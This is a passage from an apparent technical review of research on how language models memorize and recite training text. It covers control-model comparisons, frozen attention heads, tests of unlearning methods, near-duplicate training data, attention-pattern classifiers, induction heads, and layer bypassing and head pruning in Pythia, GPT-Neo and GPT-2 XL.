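Huang and colleagues examined 2,000 recited tokens from 120 memorized sequences, using the 160-million-parameter model and an injection frequency of one in 10,000. The control model predicted about 25% of these tokens correctly, so they were not evidence of recall, and the researchers excluded them and studied the rest. The share that the control model can predict is probably higher for natural text, because the sample included shuffled sequences, which are almost impossible to predict without having seen them.

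They tested the attention part and the feed-forward part of each layer separately. For a feed-forward part, they compared three conditions. In all three, the control model receives the treatment model's state from the previous layer and the output of its attention in the current layer. The feed-forward part differs as follows:

- **None:** it runs on the control model's own input.
- **In:** it runs on the treatment model's input but still uses the control model's weights.
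- **Out:** the treatment model's output replaces its output.

If *p* is the share of tokens in each condition for which the control model produces the memorized token, then

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose the control model produces 100 of 1,000 memorized tokens in the first condition, 340 in the second and 500 in the third. The feed-forward part of the treatment model adds 400 tokens, and the control model's version adds 240 given the same input, so R is 240/400, or 60%. An R near 100% would mean that training on the passages had hardly changed what this part of the layer contributes to the next token, while an R near zero would mean that the contribution depends on what those weights learned from the passages.

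Most attention and feed-forward parts had an R above 50%. The exceptions, at around 30%, were the feed-forward parts of layers 1 and 3 and the attention parts of layers 1 and 4, counting from zero. The researchers conclude that these layers probably store some of the memorized information.

The first experiment tested whether the two models' states were compatible. Replacing the control model's final states with the treatment model's gave the memorized token 85% of the time. But the interventions rarely made the control model produce more than one or two memorized tokens, and almost never four in a row. The states at the prompt therefore don't contain the whole continuation in a form that the control model can use. The treatment model has to draw again on what it learned from the passage as it generates each new token.

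An R above 50% is weaker evidence for general abilities than it may seem. The treatment model's input can include information that earlier layers recalled, and R only measures what the current layer does with it. The two models also came from the same checkpoint and trained on nearly the same data, so most of their weights should be similar. At an R of 60%, 40% of a layer's contribution still depends on weights that changed when the model learned the passages. Small changes in many layers could together produce a memorized passage even if no single layer has a low R.

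For attention, R covers all the heads in a layer together. The low value for layer 1 fits the GPT-Neo study, in which the rare-token head was in the same position, but the two studies used different models. R also can't distinguish a change in where the heads attend from a change in the information they pass on.

### Reciting with frozen attention heads

Huang and colleagues also trained three versions of the 160-million-parameter model on the passages. Training changed only the feed-forward layers in one version, only the attention heads in another, and all the weights in the third.

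When a passage appeared once in 50,000 examples, neither restricted version could memorize it. At one in 10,000, the version with frozen attention heads memorized 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as the unrestricted version. The researchers conclude that recitation requires changes to the feed-forward layers but can largely reuse attention learned from other text.

The comparison between the two restricted versions isn't quite fair, because the feed-forward layers hold 35% of Pythia's weights and the attention heads only 17%. The heads may fail to memorize a passage on their own because they have too few weights. This imbalance doesn't affect the result for frozen heads, which shows that a model can learn to recite 40 tokens without changing its heads' weights.

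Frozen parameters don't guarantee the same attention weights, though, because a head's weights also depend on the vectors it receives, and the feed-forward layers below it had changed. The attention weights for a given text must stay exactly the same only in the first layer, where heads work directly on the input vectors, assuming those vectors were frozen too. A first-layer head that favours rare tokens, like the one in the translation models, would therefore have had the same attention weights on the passage before and after the model memorized it.

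This is the paper's most informative result about attention to rare tokens and grammatical partners. If a model can recite a passage using the heads it had before training on it, attention to a rare token in the passage doesn't show that the model has memorized it. But the version with frozen heads failed at a frequency of one in 50,000, so changes to attention may help when a model sees a passage less often. The researchers don't report comparing the attention weights of a control model and a treatment model on the same passage, which would show whether any head attends differently after memorization.

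### Do both patterns occur in models that never saw the sequence?

Huang and colleagues describe the two kinds of dependency as "attending to syntactic structures and rare tokens". They cite two papers for the claim that both occur in transformers that have not seen or memorized a particular sequence. The claim is probably true, but the papers support only part of it.

The evidence on grammar comes from *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, in which BERT's heads linked grammatically related words in newspaper articles that were mostly, if not entirely, new to the model. This shows that syntactic attention doesn't require memorization. It doesn't show that the same heads are active when Pythia recites a passage, because the study didn't test recitation and BERT, unlike Pythia, isn't a left-to-right model.

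The evidence for attention to rare tokens is weaker. Tian and colleagues' theory is about distinct tokens, which need not be rare, and their experiments on real text don't show that the favoured tokens were rare.

The rare-word head in translation models and the similar head in GPT-Neo are better evidence for this half of the statement, although neither study restricted its measurements to unseen text. The frozen-attention experiment is also relevant because it shows that a model's existing heads are enough for recitation, but it doesn't identify which tokens they attend to.

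### Testing methods for removing memorized text

If recitation relies on general abilities and on information spread over many tokens, it should be hard to remove. Huang and colleagues tested this by applying three removal methods to 90 passages that GPT-Neo 125M had memorized. One, from the GPT-Neo study, retrains only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. After applying each method, they prompted the model with the original 50 tokens and with about 1,000 altered prompts per passage. Some altered prompts started or stopped at a different point in the passage, and others replaced words with similar ones.

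The table gives the average number of memorized tokens that the model still produced. For altered prompts, it counts only the most successful prompt for each passage.

| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training all weights to forget the text | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Retraining 0.1% of the weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Switching off 0.1% of neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

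After the first two methods, the model could still recite 22% of passages in full when given the original prompts and 56% when given the altered ones. Changing a small set of weights had therefore stopped the original prompts from eliciting some passages without removing those passages from the model. Switching off neurons worked better, but often made the model repeat itself when given an altered prompt.

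The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much remained, because it uses the best of about 1,000 altered prompts but only one original. Some of the shifted prompts also contained up to 20 more tokens of the passage, which makes the rest easier to predict. A model that had never seen the passages would be a useful baseline, but the paper doesn't include one in this test. Even so, the model is unlikely to have reproduced more than half the passages in full by guessing.

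### When near-copies remain in the training data

A control model shows what a model would do without having seen a passage only if the control's training data contain no close copies of that passage. Liu and colleagues studied what happens when such copies remain. They trained GPT-2-type models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and recorded whether it correctly continued the document for another 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents.

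A retrained model could still complete up to 40% of the sequences after exact matches were deleted. Many of the sequences it completed came from templates, such as study-guide citations, pages about surnames and reports on the phase of the moon.

The strictest deletion reduced the share to about 1%, but it also removed about 31% of all training tokens, compared with 0.05% for exact matches. Some of the drop could therefore come from a general loss of training data. Liu and colleagues also tested the remaining sequences on two models trained on other data. These models could complete a larger share of the sequences that remained after stricter deletions, which suggests that most of those sequences were predictable.

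Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment as part of their single training run. Their model completed 74.4% of the sequences without having seen them word for word. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean their model generalized better, since the model, data and sequences were different. Their model also trained on about six times as many tokens, which could have contained more near-copies of the sequences.

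Liu and colleagues then created near-copies deliberately. They chose three recent texts that the models were unlikely to have seen, including part of a New York Times article and a Google blog post, each about 1,000 characters long. For each text, they made 2,000 altered versions and trained existing Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on them. They altered the texts in three ways:

- They cut a text into overlapping pieces and filled the rest with random tokens. This mostly failed when the pieces were 25 tokens long.
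- They replaced tokens throughout the text with random ones. Even with half the tokens replaced, a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to recite the original.
- They randomly switched letters between upper and lower case. This generally worked too, and larger models did better.

In the last result, the training versions shared few tokens with the original text, because a tokenizer splits "aStRoLAbe" into different pieces from "astrolabe". The models still recited the original when given its opening. Finding a passage therefore doesn't require an exact match between rare tokens in the prompt and in the training text, at least after training on hundreds of versions of one text.

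These results also show that the overlap check Huang and colleagues used, a search for 50 matching characters, would miss a near-copy that differs every few words. This risk is small for most of their passages, because few near-copies of a news report exist before the event it describes. The risk is greater for code and for Wikipedia articles with standard phrasing.

### An artificial language with held-out sentences

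In natural text, nobody knows exactly how well a model could predict a sentence without having seen it. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, avoided this problem by using an invented language. It has 60 words in six classes of ten. Every sentence has one word from each of classes A to E, in that order, and one word from class U at the beginning or end.

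The five ordered classes allow 100,000 combinations. Wang and colleagues used 50,000 for training, held out the rest, and tested the models on 5,000 of the held-out combinations. Each training combination appeared in 20 sentences, one for each U word in each of its two positions. The models had seen every word in the test sentences, but never these combinations of the five ordered words.

The probability of a sentence can be expressed in bits, as the negative base-2 logarithm, so fewer bits mean a better prediction. A model that knows nothing gives each of the 60 words an equal chance at all six positions, and needs

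$$6 \log_2 60 \approx 35.44 \text{ bits}$$

A model that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which combinations were in the training data, needs one bit for the position of the U word and $\log_2 10$ bits for each of the six words:

$$1 + 6 \log_2 10 \approx 20.93 \text{ bits}$$

If a model needs fewer than 20.93 bits on average for the training sentences, it must have learned something about those particular sentences.

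Wang and colleagues trained three small left-to-right transformers. At first, all three improved equally on training and held-out sentences, moving towards 20.93 bits. Later, the smallest model stayed close to that value on both. The two larger models fell below it on training sentences and got worse on held-out ones, especially the largest model.

The researchers also measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a training sentence than to a held-out one. At the first checkpoint in this comparison, after 5,000 updates, the share was close to 50% in all three models, which indicates no preference. Each update used 128 sentences, so the models had by then seen each training combination about 13 times on average, with different U words. By the end, the share was about 88% in the middle-sized model and close to 100% in the largest.

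Most of the final gap must come from the held-out sentences. The training data contain a million different sentences, so even a model that had memorized them all would need $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.93$ bits per sentence on average, just one bit less than a model that knew only the grammar. But a model can assign an arbitrarily low probability to a held-out sentence.

In a second experiment, a word from class M was always followed by one from class N, and each pair of words occurred only once in the data. A four-layer model learned within about 1,000 updates to predict an N word after an M word, even in pairs it had never seen. This is a very simple version of a grammatical relation, but because the two words are always adjacent, a model could learn it from position alone.

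Both experiments support the view that models learn general prediction before recall. But the larger models trained on the artificial language became worse at general prediction as they memorized, whereas Huang and colleagues found that better language models memorize more. The training schedules probably explain the difference. The artificial-language models went through the same million sentences 128 times, while almost all the text the Pythia models processed between repeats of a passage was new.

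Wang and colleagues did not measure attention heads, and the words in each class were about equally frequent. Their results show that a model can learn the pattern of a sentence before it starts to favour the sentences it has seen, but they do not show whether its attention changes when it starts to favour them.

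## 2024 to 2026: Telling guessed continuations from recalled ones

The most direct way to separate recall from general prediction is to compare a model with an otherwise identical one that never saw the passage, but this requires training new models. Since 2024, several groups have instead looked for the difference inside existing models, mostly in their attention. They found that recited text with a repetitive pattern produces different attention from other recited text. They also found that disabling attention in one late layer can stop much of a model's recitation with little harm to its other abilities. But none of them compared the results with a model that had never seen the text, so it is unclear how well their categories match the difference between general prediction and recall.

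### Recite, reconstruct and recollect

Most studies treat all the text a model reproduces alike. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) divides it into three kinds by analogy with human memory. People recite a quotation they have heard many times, reconstruct a passage by remembering its general pattern and filling in the gaps, and sometimes recollect a fragment they have met only once. For language models, simple rules assign these categories to passages where the model, given 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32 exactly.

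| Category | Copies in the training data | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Recite | more than 5 | any |
| Reconstruct | 5 at most | a template that repeats or counts upwards |
| Recollect | 5 at most | no such template |

Only the "reconstruct" category describes text that a model could plausibly continue without having seen it, and it misses some of that text. A list of consecutive numbers with 1,000 copies in the training data counts as recited, even though a model could easily continue it by counting. The "recollect" category is also doubtful, because when Huang and colleagues read the rarest sequences that Pythia had memorized, they found templates, near-copies or other predictable patterns.

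### Sorting passages by their attention

Dentan and colleagues tested whether these categories correspond to differences in attention. For a passage of 64 tokens, the weights of one head form a 64-by-64 grid in which each row shows where one token attends. A line break appears as a vertical stripe because many later tokens attend to it. A repeated phrase produces a diagonal line because each token in the second copy attends to the matching part of the first.

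The researchers trained convolutional neural networks, which are best known for classifying images, to assign these grids to categories. Such a network slides small filters across its input, so it can detect a diagonal line wherever the repetition occurs. Before training, they combined the grids of all heads in a layer, so the classifier could compare layers but not individual heads.

The experiments used passages from the Pile and three Pythia models with 2.8 billion to 12 billion parameters. Each category had 4,000 training passages and 2,000 test passages. Eight classifier settings, three models and three stages of classifier training gave 144,000 test predictions per category.

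To score a category, they used F1, which penalises a classifier both for missing passages that belong there and for adding passages that don't. It is twice the number of correct assignments, divided by the sum of the passages in the category and the passages assigned to it. With the original categories, "recollect" scored lowest. The classifiers assigned 153,012 passages to it, 96,014 of them correctly:

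$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 96{,}014}{144{,}000 + 153{,}012} \approx 64.7\%$$

Dentan and colleagues then compared 54 ways of dividing the passages and chose the one with the highest minimum score. Its three categories are non-memorized, guess and recall. A recited passage counts as a guess if it follows a repeating or counting template, or if it scores at least 0.5 on either of two measures of overlap between the prompt and the continuation. One measure uses the longest series of tokens that appears in both in the same order, and the other uses shared three-token sequences. All other recited passages count as recall. The lowest F1 score rose to 89.0%.

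The table shows how the classifiers assigned the passages in each category, in percent.

| True category | Assigned to non-memorized | Assigned to guess | Assigned to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-memorized | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| Guess | 2 | 91 | 7 |
| Recall | 4 | 7 | 89 |

One passage that changed category comes from a software build file that lists many similar folder names. It had five copies and did not fit the narrow definition of a template, so it counted as "recollect" under the old rules. Its attention showed the same diagonal lines as the attention on a series of numbered drawing commands, and both passages count as guesses under the new rules. A news passage about the Germanwings pilot, with 783 copies, counts as recall.

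### Why the score rose

Part of the increase comes from using three categories instead of four, which makes them easier to tell apart. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect classifier, the lowest score still rose from about 53 to 84, so most of the improvement remains.

The wider definition of a guess contributed little. Keeping the original definition of a template and merging all other recited passages, regardless of their number of copies, already gave 87.7%. Dividing passages by their number of copies worked less well. In the extended version of Dentan and colleagues' paper, grouping templates with rarely copied text gave a lowest score of 83.1% when "rarely" meant at most five copies and 69.9% when it meant at most 1,000.

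In Dentan and colleagues' results, attention differed between text with few copies and text with many, which suggests that their conclusion of no meaningful difference is too strong. When the four-category classifiers assigned a passage from "recite" to either "recite" or "recollect", they chose correctly 82% of the time. For passages from "recollect", the figure was 88%. The attention patterns may have differed only because the two categories contain different kinds of text.

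The kind of text may also explain the high score for guesses. Whether a continuation counts as a guess depends mostly on repetition in the passage, and repetition can produce diagonal lines in attention whether or not the model has stored the passage. A classifier can therefore recognise a guess by detecting repetition, without any information about why the continuation was correct. Useful controls would be repetitive training passages that the model fails to reproduce and repetitive passages that it has never seen.

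The labels also apply to whole passages, but a model can recall some tokens of a passage and guess the rest. Huang and colleagues' control model correctly predicted about a quarter of the recited tokens without having seen the passages.

There may be no sharp boundary between guessing a continuation and recalling it. Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, followed models through several passes over their training data. Memorization seemed to depend on recognising patterns, as generalization does, and the models did not simply accumulate sequences or retain the most recent ones. If so, a pattern could help a model store a passage as well as guess it.

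### Guesses in low layers and recall in the last ones

To find out which attention weights distinguish the categories, Dentan and colleagues worked backwards through their classifiers. For each passage, they calculated how strongly each position in the attention grids could support each category. They then subtracted the average support for the wrong categories from the support for the correct one:

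$$C = B_{\text{correct}} - \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{\text{wrong}} B_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here *N* is the number of categories. The subtraction removes features that all passages share, such as tokens' attention to themselves. The researchers kept the positive values and multiplied them by the actual attention weights, so a position mattered only if it received attention.

In Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers, the evidence for guesses peaked at layer 6 and included diagonal lines connecting the continuation with similar text in the prompt. The evidence for recall was strongest in the last layer and lay just below the main diagonal, meaning that tokens attended to the few tokens before them. Layers 31 to 35 showed a similar pattern. The evidence for non-memorized passages came mostly from the middle layers.

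Dentan and colleagues suggest that a prompt triggers a few stored tokens, and that short-range attention in the last layers helps the model fill in the rest. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that many recited tokens do not depend on the prompt. But if the model fills in the rest through general prediction, the attention used to identify a passage as recalled may be part of how the model guesses.

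They also offer an explanation for the rare-token head that Stoehr and colleagues found in GPT-Neo. More than half of that study's samples were code, which often has a rigid form that makes the next tokens predictable. They think the importance of low layers in GPT-Neo comes from such regularities and probably does not extend to all recited text. The head's location fits this explanation, since it is in the second of 12 layers, the same relative depth as layer 6 of 36. However, the two studies used different models, and combining the heads in each layer hides whether one head is responsible. Code can also contain names and numbers that a model could reproduce only by recalling them.

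Dentan and colleagues call the low-layer links syntactic, but by this they mean repetition and the fixed form of code and templates. They did not test whether heads linked verbs to their objects or followed other dependency relations.

They acknowledge that their method is indirect. It identifies attention that helps a classifier, but the language model may not need that attention. They recommend ablations to check this. They also studied only Pythia and left out feed-forward layers, which had to change before Huang and colleagues' model could recite a passage.

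### Copying from the prompt

A model can continue a repeated pattern by using induction heads, which produce the kind of diagonal line that Dentan and colleagues found. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, describe how these heads work. Suppose the text so far is "The curator restored the astrolabe. The curator". A model can predict "restored" in three steps:

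1. In an earlier layer, a head that attends to the previous token records at "restored" that the word before it was "curator".
2. At the second "curator", an induction head looks for a position with that record and attends to "restored".
3. The head's output raises the probability that "restored" comes next.

This works even for random tokens. In a common test, a model receives 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 of them again, and has to predict the last one. The sequence is almost certainly not in the training data, so the model has to find the answer in the prompt. The same text provides a score for each head:

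$$\frac{1}{24} \sum_{i=1}^{24} a_{25+i,\; i+1}$$

This is the average attention weight from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. A perfect induction head would score 1.

Exact reproduction of a repetitive training passage is weak evidence that the model stored it, because the model could have copied from the prompt. Huang and colleagues excluded prompts that allow such copying, but the usual test of extractability does not.

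To study what happens when training rewards copying less, Şahin and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each on the Pile. For one, they ignored the prediction loss on any token that completed a pair of adjacent tokens already present in the same stretch of text. These tokens made up 31.7% of the data and remained in the model's input.

On the random-token test, this model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. It also had fewer strong induction heads, and its top ten had an average score of 40%, compared with 61% for the ordinary model. Six of those ten heads had the attention pattern of an induction head but made the correct token less likely, so the pattern alone does not establish what a head does.

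The induction pattern may arise easily. Copying the output of one layer from a partly trained model into an untrained one raised the untrained model's highest induction score from 0.076 to 0.122. The copied layer contained heads that attend to the previous token, so given this information, even randomly weighted heads in later layers can begin to favour matching positions.

Other abilities depended less on copying. The researchers gave both models tasks with five examples, such as naming a country's capital, where the model had to produce its own answer. The model whose training rewarded copying less did better on 13 of the 21 tasks with a statistically significant difference. When the examples never contained the correct answer, it did better on 20 of 21.

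Şahin and colleagues did not compare how much training text the two models could recite. That comparison would help show how much extractable text depends on copying from the prompt. A large drop in recitation for repetitive passages but not for others would support the distinction between guessed and recalled continuations.

### Bypassing attention in late layers

In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) tested layers directly by disabling attention in one layer at a time. They set each token's attention weight to 1 for itself and 0 for every other token. This stopped the layer from moving information between positions but left its feed-forward part working. Setting the output of attention to zero instead can make a model produce gibberish.

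The experiments tested two GPT-Neo and four Pythia models with 1.3 billion to 12 billion parameters. For each family, they used 15,000 training passages that the models could mostly recite, and measured general ability with five benchmarks.

In GPT-Neo 1.3B, bypassing attention in one of the last layers, roughly 18 to 24, often greatly reduced recitation with little effect on the benchmarks, and the model still wrote coherent text. Bypassing attention in early layers also stopped almost all recitation, but it reduced benchmark accuracy to chance. With attention bypassed in its first layer, the model continued a story about unicorns with "Of all. Is What of even though". Pythia models showed the same general trend, but bypassing attention in late layers reduced recitation less in the larger models.

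Menta and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the difference between early and late layers. For a single layer, the change in the last token's vector has an upper limit of

$$(1 + \lVert W \rVert)\, M\, (1 - \alpha) + \varepsilon$$

Here α is the attention weight the token normally gives itself, and *M* is the largest distance between its vector and that of any other token. *W* is a linear approximation of the feed-forward part, and ε allows for the error in that approximation. If α is 0.9, for example, bypassing attention removes only the tenth of the token's attention that goes to other positions, so the limit is low. Later layers can amplify the change. The argument makes it plausible that early changes do more damage, but a higher upper limit does not prove that the actual change is larger. The argument also applies to all text, not only memorized text.

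Menta and colleagues' results support the claim that recitation depends on late-layer attention more than performance on the benchmarks does. This is narrower than their conclusion that attention in late layers is mainly responsible for memorization. Recitation also depends on early attention, since it stopped when they bypassed early layers. Eichin and colleagues removed one first-layer head from Pythia 1B, which had a similar effect but caused less general damage.

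The low-layer and late-layer findings are therefore compatible. Early heads may collect information from the prompt that later layers use to choose the exact next token. Dentan and colleagues attribute guesses to low layers and recall to late layers, but Menta and colleagues did not divide their passages into these two categories. If Dentan and colleagues are right, bypassing late attention should disrupt "recall" passages more than "guess" passages.

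The comparison with benchmarks may also exaggerate how separable recitation is, because recitation requires exact wording. If a model writes "museum" instead of "gallery", the sentence may still be good, but the model has failed to recite. A fairer comparison would use another task that requires exact output, such as repeating a random sequence from the prompt. If the model could still do that task without late attention but could no longer recite, the case that late attention has a special role in recall would be much stronger.

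### Removing 729 heads from GPT-2 XL

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro greatly reduced recitation in Pythia 2.8B by pruning it, and pruning had an even larger effect in GPT-2 XL. When they removed 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads, the number of training sequences it reproduced from 32 tokens of context fell by 91.5%.

| GPT-2 XL | Heads left | Sequences reproduced | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
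| Original | 1,200 | 5,540 | 10.08 |
| Heads not needed for WikiText removed | 471 | 473 | 9.16 |
| Random heads removed | 471 | 330 | 146.82 |

To choose the heads, they used gates, as Voita and colleagues had done in translation models. They trained only the gates, not the rest of the model, to minimise

$$L = \max(0,\; L_{\text{gated}} - L_{\text{original}} - \log r) + \lambda \sum_h \sigma(\alpha_h)$$

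Head *h* stays on if $\sigma(\alpha_h)$, which is between 0 and 1, is above 0.5. The researchers set *r* to 1, so the first term penalises any increase in the prediction loss. The second term pushes the gates towards closing.

Removing random heads stopped slightly more recitation than removing the chosen heads, but it ruined the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The chosen heads therefore stand out because the model can predict WikiText without them, rather than because they are especially important for recitation. The exact result for random removal is uncertain because the paper prints identical counts for GPT-2 XL in another experiment that removed only 558 heads, so one set of numbers is probably a copying error.

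Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro propose that many heads together send a strong signal towards the memorized continuation. They looked for attention peaks, or weights above 0.95. Pruning GPT-2 XL lowered the ratio of peaks on memorized text to peaks on other training text from 1.76 to 1.32.

The study also measured how often different heads with such peaks attended most to the same position. Heads agreed more often on memorized text, and the difference shrank after pruning. But pruning left fewer peaks to compare, which could account for some of the change. The study doesn't report which tokens the heads agreed on. BERT's heads often agree on separator tokens, so agreement doesn't necessarily mean that heads have found useful evidence.

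The model was also much more confident about memorized text. Before pruning, the gap between the scores of its two most likely next tokens averaged 7.68 on memorized text and 2.02 on other text. A gap of 7.68 makes the most likely token about 2,200 times as probable as the second, and a gap of 2.02 makes it about 7.5 times as probable. After pruning, the average gaps fell to 3.86 and 1.76.

It is hard to tell whether sharp peaks in a model's induction heads come from recall or from predictability, because a repeated sequence of random tokens can also make the model confident and produce sharp peaks, even though the model has never stored the sequence. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro leave a comparison with equally predictable unmemorized text to future work, along with tests of whether the peaks cause the confidence.

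### Heads shared between domains and heads that store phrases

Chen and colleagues ablated single heads in 20 models from six families and also compared the most important fifth of heads for different passages and domains. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of heads on both, divided by the number on either. In Pythia 12B, this overlap averaged 68% for two passages from the same domain but only 15% for two domains, compared with 11% for random lists. In the two models they examined most closely, the heads that many domains shared were mostly in the early to middle layers, so the study doesn't support a simple link between recall and the last layers. The distribution also varied between model families, so results from Pythia may not apply to others.

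Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, measured the complexity of single heads by making small random changes to their weights and recording how much the prediction loss typically rose. A head that follows a simple rule should tolerate more of these changes than one that stores many separate phrases. In a small model with two layers of eight heads, induction heads and a head that matched brackets had low complexity. Heads that stored common word sequences, such as "Associated Press" or "prevent ... from", had higher complexity. Among the heads that stored sequences, the number stored accounted for about 80% of the variation in complexity in each layer. The bracket head mostly attended to the opening bracket, so it is an example of attention to structure that involves little storage. But the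 model had no feed-forward layers, so its heads may have had to store more than usual. The stored sequences were also common phrases, and knowing these is different from recalling a particular passage.

### Attention to rare tokens

None of these studies measured how much attention heads give to rare tokens. In Dentan and colleagues' grids, a head that always attended to "astrolabe" would produce a vertical stripe like those at line breaks. Their classifiers could have used such stripes, but the researchers did not record how frequent the attended tokens were. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro counted peaks in attention without separating rare tokens from common ones, and Menta and colleagues disabled all the heads in a layer at once.

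Chen and colleagues measured how frequent the tokens in the text were, but not whether attention depended on that frequency. Tokens in memorized sequences tended to be more frequent than those in unmemorized ones. The counts are approximate because the search tool used a different tokenizer from most of the models. Even so, a study that compares attention to rare tokens in the two groups would need to match them for frequency as well as predictability. Otherwise, a head could appear to attend less to rare tokens during recitation only because the recited text contains fewer of them.
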